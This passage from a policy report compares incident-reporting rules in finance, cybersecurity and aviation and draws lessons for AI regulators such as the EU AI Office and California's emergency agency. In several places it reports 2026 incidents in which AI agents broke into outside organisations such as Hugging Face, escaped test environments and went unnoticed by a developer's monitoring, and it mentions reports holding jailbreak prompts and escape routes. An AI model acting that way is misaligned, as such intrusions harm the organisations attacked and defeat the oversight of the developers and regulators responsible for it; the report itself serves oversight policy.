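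This help matters more to a water company, which may have few security staff, than to a large bank. But an early warning may contain too little information for the response team to reply with specific advice. The phone call that follows is probably more useful, if the team has someone available outside working hours.

When an incident concerns two or more member states, the authority must inform the other states concerned and ENISA without undue delay. After consulting the company, it can also inform the public if public awareness would help prevent or contain an incident.

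The statistics take longer to circulate. ENISA receives the countries' summaries every three months but shares its findings with national authorities and response teams only every six months. Such figures might show that ransomware is spreading among water companies, but a water company couldn't use them to work out which software to patch.

### Poor data in DORA's first year

DORA's 2028 review will need better data than firms supplied in the first year. About 93% of submissions were accepted into the European Supervisory Authorities' database, but the authorities had only basic checks, which they ran after the reports arrived. They also had to standardise formats, harmonise country codes, translate some entries into English and work out which version of a report was the latest. The 93% is therefore the share of submissions that were usable, and far fewer may have been accurate.

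The financial figures were the least reliable. Firms must report how much money they recovered after an incident, and about a third made entries that the authorities couldn't reconcile with one another. Most of the rest reported recovering nothing, and only about 3% of incidents had a positive figure. Many of the reported zero costs are also hard to believe. Nobody can use the 2025 data to estimate what ICT failures cost European finance, let alone judge whether the reports are worth the effort.

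Differences in national practice are harder to correct than badly formatted entries. If one country's supervisors require banks to tick every category that applies and another's accept a single tick, the stricter country will appear to have more kinds of failure. The authorities attribute these differences to the newness of the rules and expect them to shrink as supervisors compare their approaches.

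For 2026 the authorities planned a new IT tool that would run automated checks on the reports they receive from national supervisors and provide feedback. They also planned to help those supervisors follow up on overdue cases among the 15% of incidents without a final report. Automated checks will catch a date in a field meant for money, but they won't catch a cost of zero that should have been €40,000 or a "system failure" that was really an employee's mistake. Only someone who knows the firm is likely to notice those errors.

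### US examiners who already know the bank

The US system depends on such people. The OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC gave five uses for notifications. The table sorts these uses by who mainly benefits.

| Use of the notification | Who or what mainly benefits |
|---|---|
| Noticing emerging threats early | Other banks |
| Assessing the threat to the bank and acting on it | The reporting bank |
| Approving requests for help through the Treasury | The reporting bank |
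| Giving banks information and guidance | The reporting bank and others |
| Comparing incidents across banks | Future guidance and supervision |

The agencies also had a reason specific to banking for wanting early notice. If a computer failure stops a bank from meeting its obligations, depositors may lose confidence and withdraw their money. Regulators who hear of the failure early have a better chance of preventing a run.

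The rule doesn't commit the agencies to any of these uses. One commenter asked them to consult the public on the procedures they would follow after receiving a notice, but the final rule contains no such procedures.

A US notice can be a phone call with no details, and it is useful mainly because the person who answers may already know the bank. According to the OCC's *Cybersecurity and Financial System Resilience Report* (2026), the agency had about 2,071 examiners for 1,010 institutions in September 2025, or roughly two each. It fully examines every bank every 12 to 18 months, and each cycle includes an assessment of IT and cybersecurity. Most examiners also have to review loans, liquidity and other areas, so two per bank overstates the attention IT gets. The OCC has IT specialists for complex cases and trains its general examiners to assess IT at simpler community banks.

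An incident reported to the OCC becomes part of a supervisory process that is already under way. When a bank calls to report that its online banking is down, the examiner may know which supplier runs the system, what the last examination found about the bank's backup arrangements, and whether the OCC had already told the board to improve them. The OCC usually raises such concerns with the bank's board and management as "matters requiring attention" and later checks what the bank has done. For violations or unsafe practices, it can go further and impose public orders and fines.

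Some of what examiners learn also reaches other banks. The three agencies jointly examine significant technology suppliers and make the resulting reports available to the banks that use those suppliers. The OCC also passes on threat alerts when it thinks this is appropriate.

The number of notifications the agencies receive is less clear. They forecast about 150 a year, based on supervisory records and on suspicious activity reports from 2019 and 2020. To find likely cases, they searched for terms such as "ransomware" and "trojan", which would miss failed software upgrades, although the rule covers those too. In Europe, a tenth of major incidents in 2025 involved cybersecurity. If all 150 forecast incidents were cyberattacks and the American mix resembled Europe's, the true total would be about 1,500. That is an extreme case, because the supervisory records included some failures that were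 not cyberattacks and DORA's thresholds are lower. The agencies warned that their forecast could be too high or too low.

The OCC's report describes the notification rule in its account of bank supervision but doesn't give the number of notices the agency received, and it's unclear whether any of the three agencies has published a total elsewhere. If notices were spread evenly across institutions, the OCC's share of the forecast would be about 30 a year. Even 100 a year would be only one for every 20 examiners, so notifications probably add little to what the agency already learns about banks in other ways.

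### Whether reporting reduces incidents

A reporting system can work as designed without preventing outages. Firms filed 3,383 reports, but that number doesn't show that they had fewer or shorter incidents as a result. The US agencies said in 2021 that they lacked the information to quantify their rule's benefits, though they expected the benefits to outweigh its small costs.

In a survey that the European Supervisory Authorities cite, the share of banks reporting at least one successful cyberattack that led to a major incident fell from 35% to 28%. Incident reporting may not have contributed to this drop. The number of attacks was also falling, and banks were preparing for DORA's other requirements, such as tests of their systems and stricter contracts with suppliers.

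The closest evidence comes from US data breach laws. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) found that requiring firms to tell consumers about breaches reduced identity theft caused by breaches by about 6% on average. Kesari found a 10.1% reduction for laws that also require a report to the state attorney general. These results are a weak guide to DORA because public disclosure lets consumers watch for fraud and puts the firm's reputation at risk, while a confidential report to a bank supervisor does neither.

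Supervisors could use DORA's thresholds to test whether reporting itself helps. Because banks also log the incidents they don't report, a supervisor could compare outages that just crossed a threshold with similar ones that just missed it, for example two hours and ten minutes of downtime against an hour and fifty. If reporting helps, the faults that banks had to report should recur less often in their logs over the following year. This would be much better evidence than a count of reports, but well-run banks may be better at restoring service just before the threshold, which could skew the comparison. It would also miss any benefit to other banks.

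No AI regulator will have enough incidents for such a comparison. It would have to trace individual warnings and check whether they led another developer to find or fix something. In one good example from July 2026, Anthropic discovered its own intrusions after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. But Anthropic was responding to a public announcement, so the case is evidence for sharing information quickly and doesn't show whether a regulator would have passed it on.

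### Few countries have a working recipient

In most countries, developers have no well-established place to report AI incidents. The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, compared 24 countries in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), using public information up to 31 August 2026. Only six had an official channel for AI incidents, a legal duty to report them and published records of an authority receiving or handling a specific case.

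This standard is easy to meet, because one published record since 2024 could satisfy the last condition, and the comparison doesn't test whether the authority handled the case well. But the researchers counted an arrangement as absent if they found no public evidence of it, so they may have missed countries that handle reports confidentially. They also excluded general cybersecurity rules that didn't explicitly mention AI.

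More countries seem prepared to respond to AI incidents than to receive reports of them. Around 40% of the 24 countries had reasonably stable arrangements for emergency response and later review, compared with a quarter for incident reporting. Only seven had comparable arrangements for sharing information about AI risks across borders and holding joint exercises, so few countries could currently take part in a system like DORA's, where one country's supervisor passes reports to another's.

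*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), which covers some of the same countries, found a similar gap. Of its 105 records on serious incident reporting, 27 are provisions that impose or recommend a duty to report, and the other 78 confirm that a provision is missing. Jurisdictions with more AI provisions overall don't necessarily have more on incident reporting. Across the study's four areas, Australia has 45 provisions and the UK has 44, but each has only two on incident reporting. Israel has eight in all, and three of them concern incident reporting.

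### The AI Office and California's emergency agency

The AI Office has strong powers to follow up on a report. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a general-purpose model, request access to the model and its source code, and restrict its sale. It can also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

The office, however, has no routine like that of the OCC, whose examiners visit banks every 12 to 18 months even if nothing has gone wrong. The Commission can evaluate a model when the documents it has obtained are not enough to judge compliance, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It will therefore tend to learn about a developer during a dispute, when the company's lawyers are reviewing every answer.

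In 2025 the Commission put the AI Office's staff at more than 125, but many of them worked on research, innovation and general policy. As few as 30 people who could read an agent's logs might be enough for a handful of developers. Even with such staff and every legal power, an authority could still fail to find out what happened if the developer hadn't kept the right records. Sidhu and colleagues note that an investigator needs to know what an agent did, which permissions it had and who approved any changes, and they warn that the memory systems of today's agents may not support such an investigation.

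Article 55 also doesn't require the AI Office to do anything in return for a report, such as replying to the developer, warning other developers or producing yearly statistics. If OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face break-in only to the AI Office, the office would have had no clear duty to alert Anthropic. DORA's arrangements for passing on information are slow and vague, but they at least require someone to consider who else should know.

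Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services must review AI developers' reports of critical safety incidents. The office mainly deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, though it also houses the state's cybersecurity centre. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the law, each report must give the date, explain why the incident qualifies, describe it plainly and state whether it involved internal use of a model. But SB 53 gives the office no power to inspect a developer or test its models, and only the attorney general can seek penalties.

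The agency does have something that resembles regular supervision. Large developers must send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Staff could learn from these summaries which safeguards a developer relies on before one of them fails. But the developer writes both the assessment and the summary, and nobody from the state checks either against what happens inside the company.

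PolicyRisk's summary says that the agency may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor and other agencies, after weighing trade secrets and security, but it doesn't list other developers. From 2027 the agency must also produce a yearly anonymised summary of the incidents it has reviewed, much like the European one. Because there are so few developers, it would either identify the company or be too vague to learn from. It would be more useful to send the other developers a short private warning within days that describes only the weakness.

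California's rules are already changing for other reasons. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes an order that Governor Gavin Newsom issued in September amid alarm over rogue AI incidents. The order revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier. In November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight. Publicity can therefore change the rules without a reporting system, but only in response to incidents that become public.

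New York may have an advantage because its new AI office will belong to a department that already examines banks. The department's examiners know how to question a company about a failed control, even if they have never seen that kind of control.

### Whether embedded evaluators could act as examiners

Two AI developers have begun to let outsiders observe their work from inside the company. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to its own employees', and likened them to resident bank examiners. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

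| | OCC examiners | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Federal law | Agreement with the company | Agreements with the company |
| What they can examine | The whole bank, with a focus on its main risks | Much of what an employee could see | An agreed scope |
| Company's influence on publication | Examination findings go to the bank and are mostly confidential | Can require narrow redactions but cannot veto a report | Can redact confidential information and request delays |
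| Power to require changes | Yes | No | No |

Embedded evaluators could supply much of the background knowledge that the AI Office and California lack. Someone who has spent six months working inside a developer knows which alerts are routine, which safeguards the engineers trust and who would have to approve a risky test. If the company reported that an agent had left its test environment, this person could tell whether the explanation made sense. METR also works with both companies, so its staff might notice if they have the same weakness, as bank regulators do when they compare incidents across banks. However, METR's duty to keep each company's secrets may limit what it can tell the other.

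The evaluators are less likely to discover incidents themselves. OpenAI's own monitoring missed the Hugging Face agent among millions of records, and a few outsiders can't read that many either. But they could check that the monitoring works, for example by planting a harmless violation and seeing how long the company takes to find it.

Embedded evaluators lack the authority of bank examiners. An OCC examiner's concerns go to an agency that can order the bank to act, and the bank can't end the examination if it dislikes the findings. An embedded evaluator can publish a critical report but can't make anyone respond to it. The evaluator's access also depends on a voluntary agreement that the company could decline to renew, so even a scrupulous evaluator might hesitate to publish a report that could end it. Bank examiners who spend years with one bank can also grow too sympathetic to it, but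 they don't need its permission to return.

Under the AI Act, the experts the AI Office appoints to test a model must be independent of AI providers, so these evaluators, who have employee-like access to a provider, may not qualify. A more modest arrangement would leave them where they are and give them a right to contact the regulator without the company's approval when they learn of an incident the company hasn't reported. The regulator would then decide whether to use its own powers. The arrangement would also need a rule protecting the evaluators' access while the regulator investigates, because the company could otherwise respond by ending its agreement with them.

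## Confidentiality, liability and the willingness to report

A regulator can't respond to an incident it doesn't know about, and the firm that had the incident often has reasons not to report it. The regulator might fine the firm for the weakness that caused the incident. Customers might leave, or sue and use the report as evidence, and rivals might learn how the firm works. Wei and Heim find that people and companies commonly give legal uncertainty and fear of liability as top reasons for not reporting. In a survey of healthcare providers that they cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report an incident if the other side in a lawsuit could not obtain the report.

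Some firms respond without disclosing much. When the US road safety regulator's requirements were unclear, carmakers denied that defects existed or affected safety, and one later recalled cars for the same defects. Wei and Heim also warn that a firm expecting lawsuits may deliberately keep fewer records. That would be especially damaging in AI, where logs may be the only evidence of what an agent did.

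A regulator can make silence more expensive or make reporting cheaper. Suppose poor security at a bank has caused an incident, and the fine for poor security is $F$. If the bank reports the incident, it pays that fine with probability $q$. If it stays silent, the regulator finds out anyway with probability $p$ and adds a second fine, $R$, for not reporting. If only fines matter, reporting is cheaper when

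$$qF < p(F+R)$$

If a report has a 50% chance of leading to a fine and an unreported incident has a 10% chance of discovery, the extra fine for silence, $R$, must be more than four times the fine for the incident, $F$, to make reporting less expensive on average. If the chance of discovery is also 50%, any extra fine is enough. This is only a sketch, since lawsuits and reputation may matter more than fines. But it suggests penalties for silence work poorly when outsiders are unlikely to find out, as with many failures inside an AI laboratory.

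### Secrecy and penalties in the financial rules

US banks get strong confidentiality for the incidents they report. The OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC apply their confidentiality rules to a notice under the 36-hour rule and to any other information the bank gives them about the incident. Freedom-of-information requests can't normally obtain this material, because US law exempts records of bank supervision. A bank can also give its supervisor a privileged document, such as its lawyers' analysis of a breach, and still withhold it from opponents in court.

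This protection doesn't cover the underlying facts, so a customer who sues over an outage can still demand the bank's own logs. The protection also doesn't shield the bank from its regulator. The OCC publishes its formal enforcement actions, including fines.

DORA binds everyone who works or has worked for a supervisor to professional secrecy. It leaves penalties to national law and sets no EU-wide maximum for financial firms. When choosing a penalty, supervisors must consider how well the firm cooperated, which gives firms some reason to report promptly. Once a penalty is final, the supervisor normally publishes it with the firm's name, but can withhold the name if publication would do disproportionate damage.

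Under NIS2, the mere act of notifying an incident must not increase an organisation's liability, but this does not give the organisation immunity for what the report reveals. Suppose a water company reports an attack that succeeded because it had ignored a software update for a year. The authority can still fine the company for the missing update, which the authority might never have discovered without the report. For essential entities, countries must set the maximum fine for poor security or failure to report at no less than €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. DORA's article on incident reporting has no clause protecting organisations from added liability for notifying.

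### Telling investors as well as the supervisor

A publicly traded US bank may have to report a cyberattack privately to its regulator and also disclose it to the public. Since December 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, has required public companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning serious enough that a reasonable investor would want to know. They disclose it under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form for important company news.

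Few incidents reach this level. Debevoise's *Lessons Learned* (2025) reports that in May 2024 SEC staff discouraged companies from using Item 1.05 for immaterial incidents. In the next two years, 29 companies filed under Item 1.05 and 50 used a voluntary part of the form, according to American Banker's *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule*.

The rule seems to have made disclosure faster. Bell (2026), in *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosures and Capital Markets*, found that companies disclosed breaches far sooner after discovering them. Their first filings became shorter and less specific, but companies more often followed them with further filings. Share prices reacted more strongly to 8-K filings than to other breach disclosures, even after Bell controlled for severity, so investors apparently found the 8-K filings useful or at least easy to absorb. *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity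 Incidents* (2025), which covers 54 filings by 36 companies, found that share prices fell on average, and fell more at smaller companies. Some of that fall was presumably a reaction to the attack itself and would have happened whenever investors learned of it.

Five banking trade groups want the SEC to scrap the requirement. In SIFMA's *Petition for Rulemaking* (2025), they argue that it forces companies to go public before they have finished investigating, conflicts with confidential reporting and discourages candid internal discussion. They also say that criminals use it for extortion. In November 2023 a ransomware gang reported its own victim, the software company MeridianLink, to the SEC for failing to disclose the attack. (The duty to file began only the following month, so MeridianLink had not missed a deadline.)

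The groups also fear that filings lead attackers to banks that are already weakened. Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told American Banker that this was "a stretch", because companies don't have to say which weakness the attacker exploited. A trade group official replied that AI systems could monitor the filings and automatically scan every bank named in them. As evidence against this fear, American Banker cites two assessments, from 2024 and January 2025, which found that AI had changed attackers' methods little. These assessments are too old to settle the question, because AI agents broke into several real organisations in 2026.

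Dalton's more useful point is that public and confidential disclosure serve different purposes. Defenders need technical detail, and investors need to know how well a company manages its risks. An AI law could likewise require developers to give the details to a regulator and a short statement to the public. But the SEC's materiality test would be the wrong trigger for disclosure, because an agent's escape might cost its developer nothing and so matter little to investors.

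### The breach at the OCC

Confidential reporting also requires a regulator that can keep secrets. From May 2023 until February 2025, intruders could read email at the OCC.

S&P Global reports that Microsoft alerted the OCC to suspicious activity. According to the OCC statement in Markets Media's *OCC Notifies Congress Major Information Security Incident* (2025), the agency learned on 11 February 2025 that an administrative account was behaving oddly, and it cut off the access the next day. On 26 February it told the public about a "limited number" of affected accounts, and in April it notified Congress of a major incident. The intruders had reached more than 100 accounts, as Banking Dive reports, and about 150,000 emails. Some of the emails contained highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition that the OCC used in its examinations. Fortune (2025) reported that the culprit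 was unknown.

After the OCC was hacked, JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon stopped sharing information with it electronically, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan, BNY Limit Information Sharing With OCC After Hack* (2025). S&P Global reports that Bank of America did the same. Banks have 36 hours to notify the OCC of a serious incident. But on 15 April, 62 days after confirming its own breach, the OCC was still only planning to tell individual banks whether their data was involved, according to ABA Banking Journal's *OCC publishes letter with details about agency data breach* (2025).

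The OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC responded with a joint statement on 16 July 2026. Banks will identify which documents they consider highly sensitive. Orrick's *Federal banking agencies coordinate handling of ‘highly sensitive’ exam materials* (2026) gives network diagrams and detailed results of penetration tests (simulated attacks) as examples. The agencies will then consider reading these documents at the bank or on the bank's systems, or accepting redacted versions. SIFMA's *Strengthening Sensitive Data Sharing Practices Between Supervised Institutions and Financial Regulators* suggests similar methods, including screen-sharing.

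The agencies also promised to tell affected banks about a breach within 72 hours. *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks* (Pape, 2026) points out that nobody can enforce this promise, whereas the banks' 36-hour duty is a codified rule. The deadline is also weak. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies issue joint statement on handling of highly sensitive information* (2026) sets it at 72 hours "after discovery", but the wording quoted in ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies promise new approach for handling sensitive information* (2026) starts the count only once the agency has reason to believe a compromise occurred and has determined which banks it affects. Under that wording, the OCC could have taken months to notify banks in 2025 and still kept the promise, because it first had to work out whose information was in 150,000 emails.

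### Reports that describe dangerous models

A leaked AI incident report could be more dangerous than most leaked bank documents. It might include the prompts that got a model to explain how to make a pathogen, or the route an agent took out of its test environment. While a stolen network diagram helps someone attack one bank, a stolen method for getting past a model's safeguards might work on several companies' models, which the developers may not be able to fix quickly.

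Wei and Heim observe that sharing details of security vulnerabilities carries risks, while sharing information about safety hazards is essential to learning. A report on an escaped agent may contain both kinds of information. A regulator can reduce the risk by asking for very little in the first notice. Someone who stole only the notices sent under the US 36-hour rule would learn little beyond which banks had reported incidents.

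The July 2026 statement offers a reasonable model for the later reports. The AI regulator would hold a description of the incident, and its staff would inspect the dangerous material on the developer's own machines. The drawback is that the developer would control the evidence while under scrutiny. The developer could give the regulator a cryptographic hash of its logs, a short code computed from the files that would no longer match if anyone altered them, but a hash can't show that the logs were complete in the first place. Warnings to other developers could name the safeguard to check without explaining how to defeat it.

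### Aviation's separation of reporting from punishment

Besides keeping reports confidential, US aviation protects the people who file them from punishment. The reporting system, which NASA runs, grew out of a December 1974 crash in which an airliner flew into a mountain on its way to Washington's Dulles airport. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had nearly made the same mistake, but that airline had warned only its own pilots.

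Suppose a pilot strays into restricted airspace but causes no harm. The pilot sends a report to NASA, whose staff remove anything that identifies the pilot before adding the report to a database. With certain exceptions, the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), can't use the report in enforcement. If the FAA learns of the violation in some other way, it can still record the violation but waives the penalty, as long as the pilot reported within 10 days, acted inadvertently and had no violation in the previous five years. These protections don't cover accidents or crimes.

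The argument for this separation is that people won't report mistakes only they know about to someone who can take away their licence, and NASA can't take away licences. Wei and Heim add that regulators sometimes avoid soliciting reports that might reflect badly on themselves, a problem that bodies without regulatory power largely avoid. They also credit the system's success partly to the FAA involving the industry early in its design.

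An AI version might send near-miss reports to an independent body that could publish the lessons but not punish anyone. The regulator could still investigate using evidence it obtained elsewhere. This would lower $q$, the chance that reporting leads to a fine, in the inequality above.

### Why immunity might suit AI developers less well

Immunity can excuse conduct that deserves punishment. A pilot who misreads a chart has made an honest mistake and was probably also in danger from it, whereas a company that leaves an agent unmonitored to save money has made a business decision. If reporting the resulting incident removed the penalty, the company could keep leaving agents unmonitored and report each incident to avoid punishment. The FAA's conditions would help, but it is hard to decide whether a company's conduct was "inadvertent" when one team didn't know about a risk and another had warned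 of it for months.

There are also thousands of pilots, and they don't compete with one another as developers do. Removing names protects pilots but would hardly disguise one of five companies. Wei and Heim doubt that aviation's system would transfer to AI because developers have been reluctant to share technical information. They also note that labour unions help run another of the FAA's voluntary programmes, while AI has virtually no unions. They add that close cooperation between developers and their regulator could lead the regulator to serve the industry.

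These objections apply mainly to immunity for companies. The closest AI counterpart to a pilot is an engineer. An engineer who left a test machine connected to the internet could report the mistake to an independent body without the employer gaining any protection. Readers might guess the company, but frontier developers employ thousands of people, so the engineer would be harder to identify unless only a few people had worked on the test. The employer could still be liable, so the engineer would also need protection from being fired.

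### Combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* that no single source of reports is enough. It recommends making companies report certain incidents, letting individuals and groups report others voluntarily, and giving the public and journalists an easy way to report. An independent agency would investigate significant cases, as accident investigators do in transport.

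The case against relying on voluntary reporting rests partly on healthcare, where CSET found that it missed incidents and produced data that could not be compared. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 90% of the reports in the FDA's central database come from manufacturers that are legally required to file them. But compulsory reports come only from organisations that the law covers and that have noticed the problem. The 2026 incidents support this point, since OpenAI disclosed one of its own and outside researchers uncovered two others.

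Combining the channels also creates problems. US cybersecurity already has at least 45 reporting requirements across 22 federal agencies, some of which duplicate others. CSET wants one federal framework with minimum requirements so that reports from different sources are comparable. If voluntary reports came with immunity, the law would also have to stop companies from using the voluntary channel to gain immunity for incidents they are required to report.

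### Penalties and whistleblowers under the AI laws

The maximum penalties for failing to report differ greatly between AI laws. The European Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million. California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation and applies them only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a single penalty is always less than 0.2% of the developer's revenue. New York's RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

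California protects incident reports from publicity more clearly than the EU does. SB 53 exempts developers' incident reports from the state's public-records law. The AI Act requires authorities to protect confidential business information, but documents held by the Commission remain subject to the EU's general rules on public access, which have exceptions for commercial interests and investigations. Neither law has a liability clause like NIS2's. The no-admission statement on the Commission's reporting template gives a company much less assurance than a statute would.

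Whistleblowers can make up for weak penalties because they raise the chance of discovery, $p$. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended protecting them, along with safe harbours for outside evaluators (legal protection for people who test models in good faith). SB 53 adopted only the whistleblower protection. It bars developers from retaliating against employees who warn the attorney general or federal authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel. But the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so a network engineer who notices a strange connection may not qualify.

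The EU protects a wider group, including contractors and former staff, and since August 2026 it has also protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. The AI Office has run an anonymous channel for such reports since November 2025. But reporters are protected only if they have reasonable grounds to think there was a breach, and lawyers disagree about whether even the Hugging Face break-in was reportable. European employment protections might also do little to help an engineer in San Francisco.

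### Whether disclosure paid in 2026

Anthropic earned some praise for its published report, but by December the Commission was reportedly preparing formal cases against Anthropic and OpenAI, which had also disclosed publicly. Accounts of those planned cases don't mention Google, which told the public about Gemini's intrusions only when a newspaper asked. A cautious lawyer at another developer could conclude that publishing is a mistake.

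That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. The Commission may have chosen these companies because of what their agents did, regardless of who disclosed it. Silence might not have helped OpenAI either, since Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI. OpenAI also drew criticism over the wiki and RubyGems, which outsiders revealed.

Nobody outside the AI companies knows how many incidents they have kept to themselves, or whether fear of liability was the reason. Confidentiality makes this harder to find out, because the public can't obtain any reports of critical safety incidents that developers have filed with California, and the state's first yearly summary isn't due until 2027. It is also unclear whether people suing a developer could obtain its reports through a court.

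The Commission's treatment of OpenAI may provide the first real evidence on whether disclosing an incident benefits the developer. If the Commission fined OpenAI for several incidents and was visibly more lenient about the one the company had published than about those outsiders found, other developers would have a reason to disclose their own.
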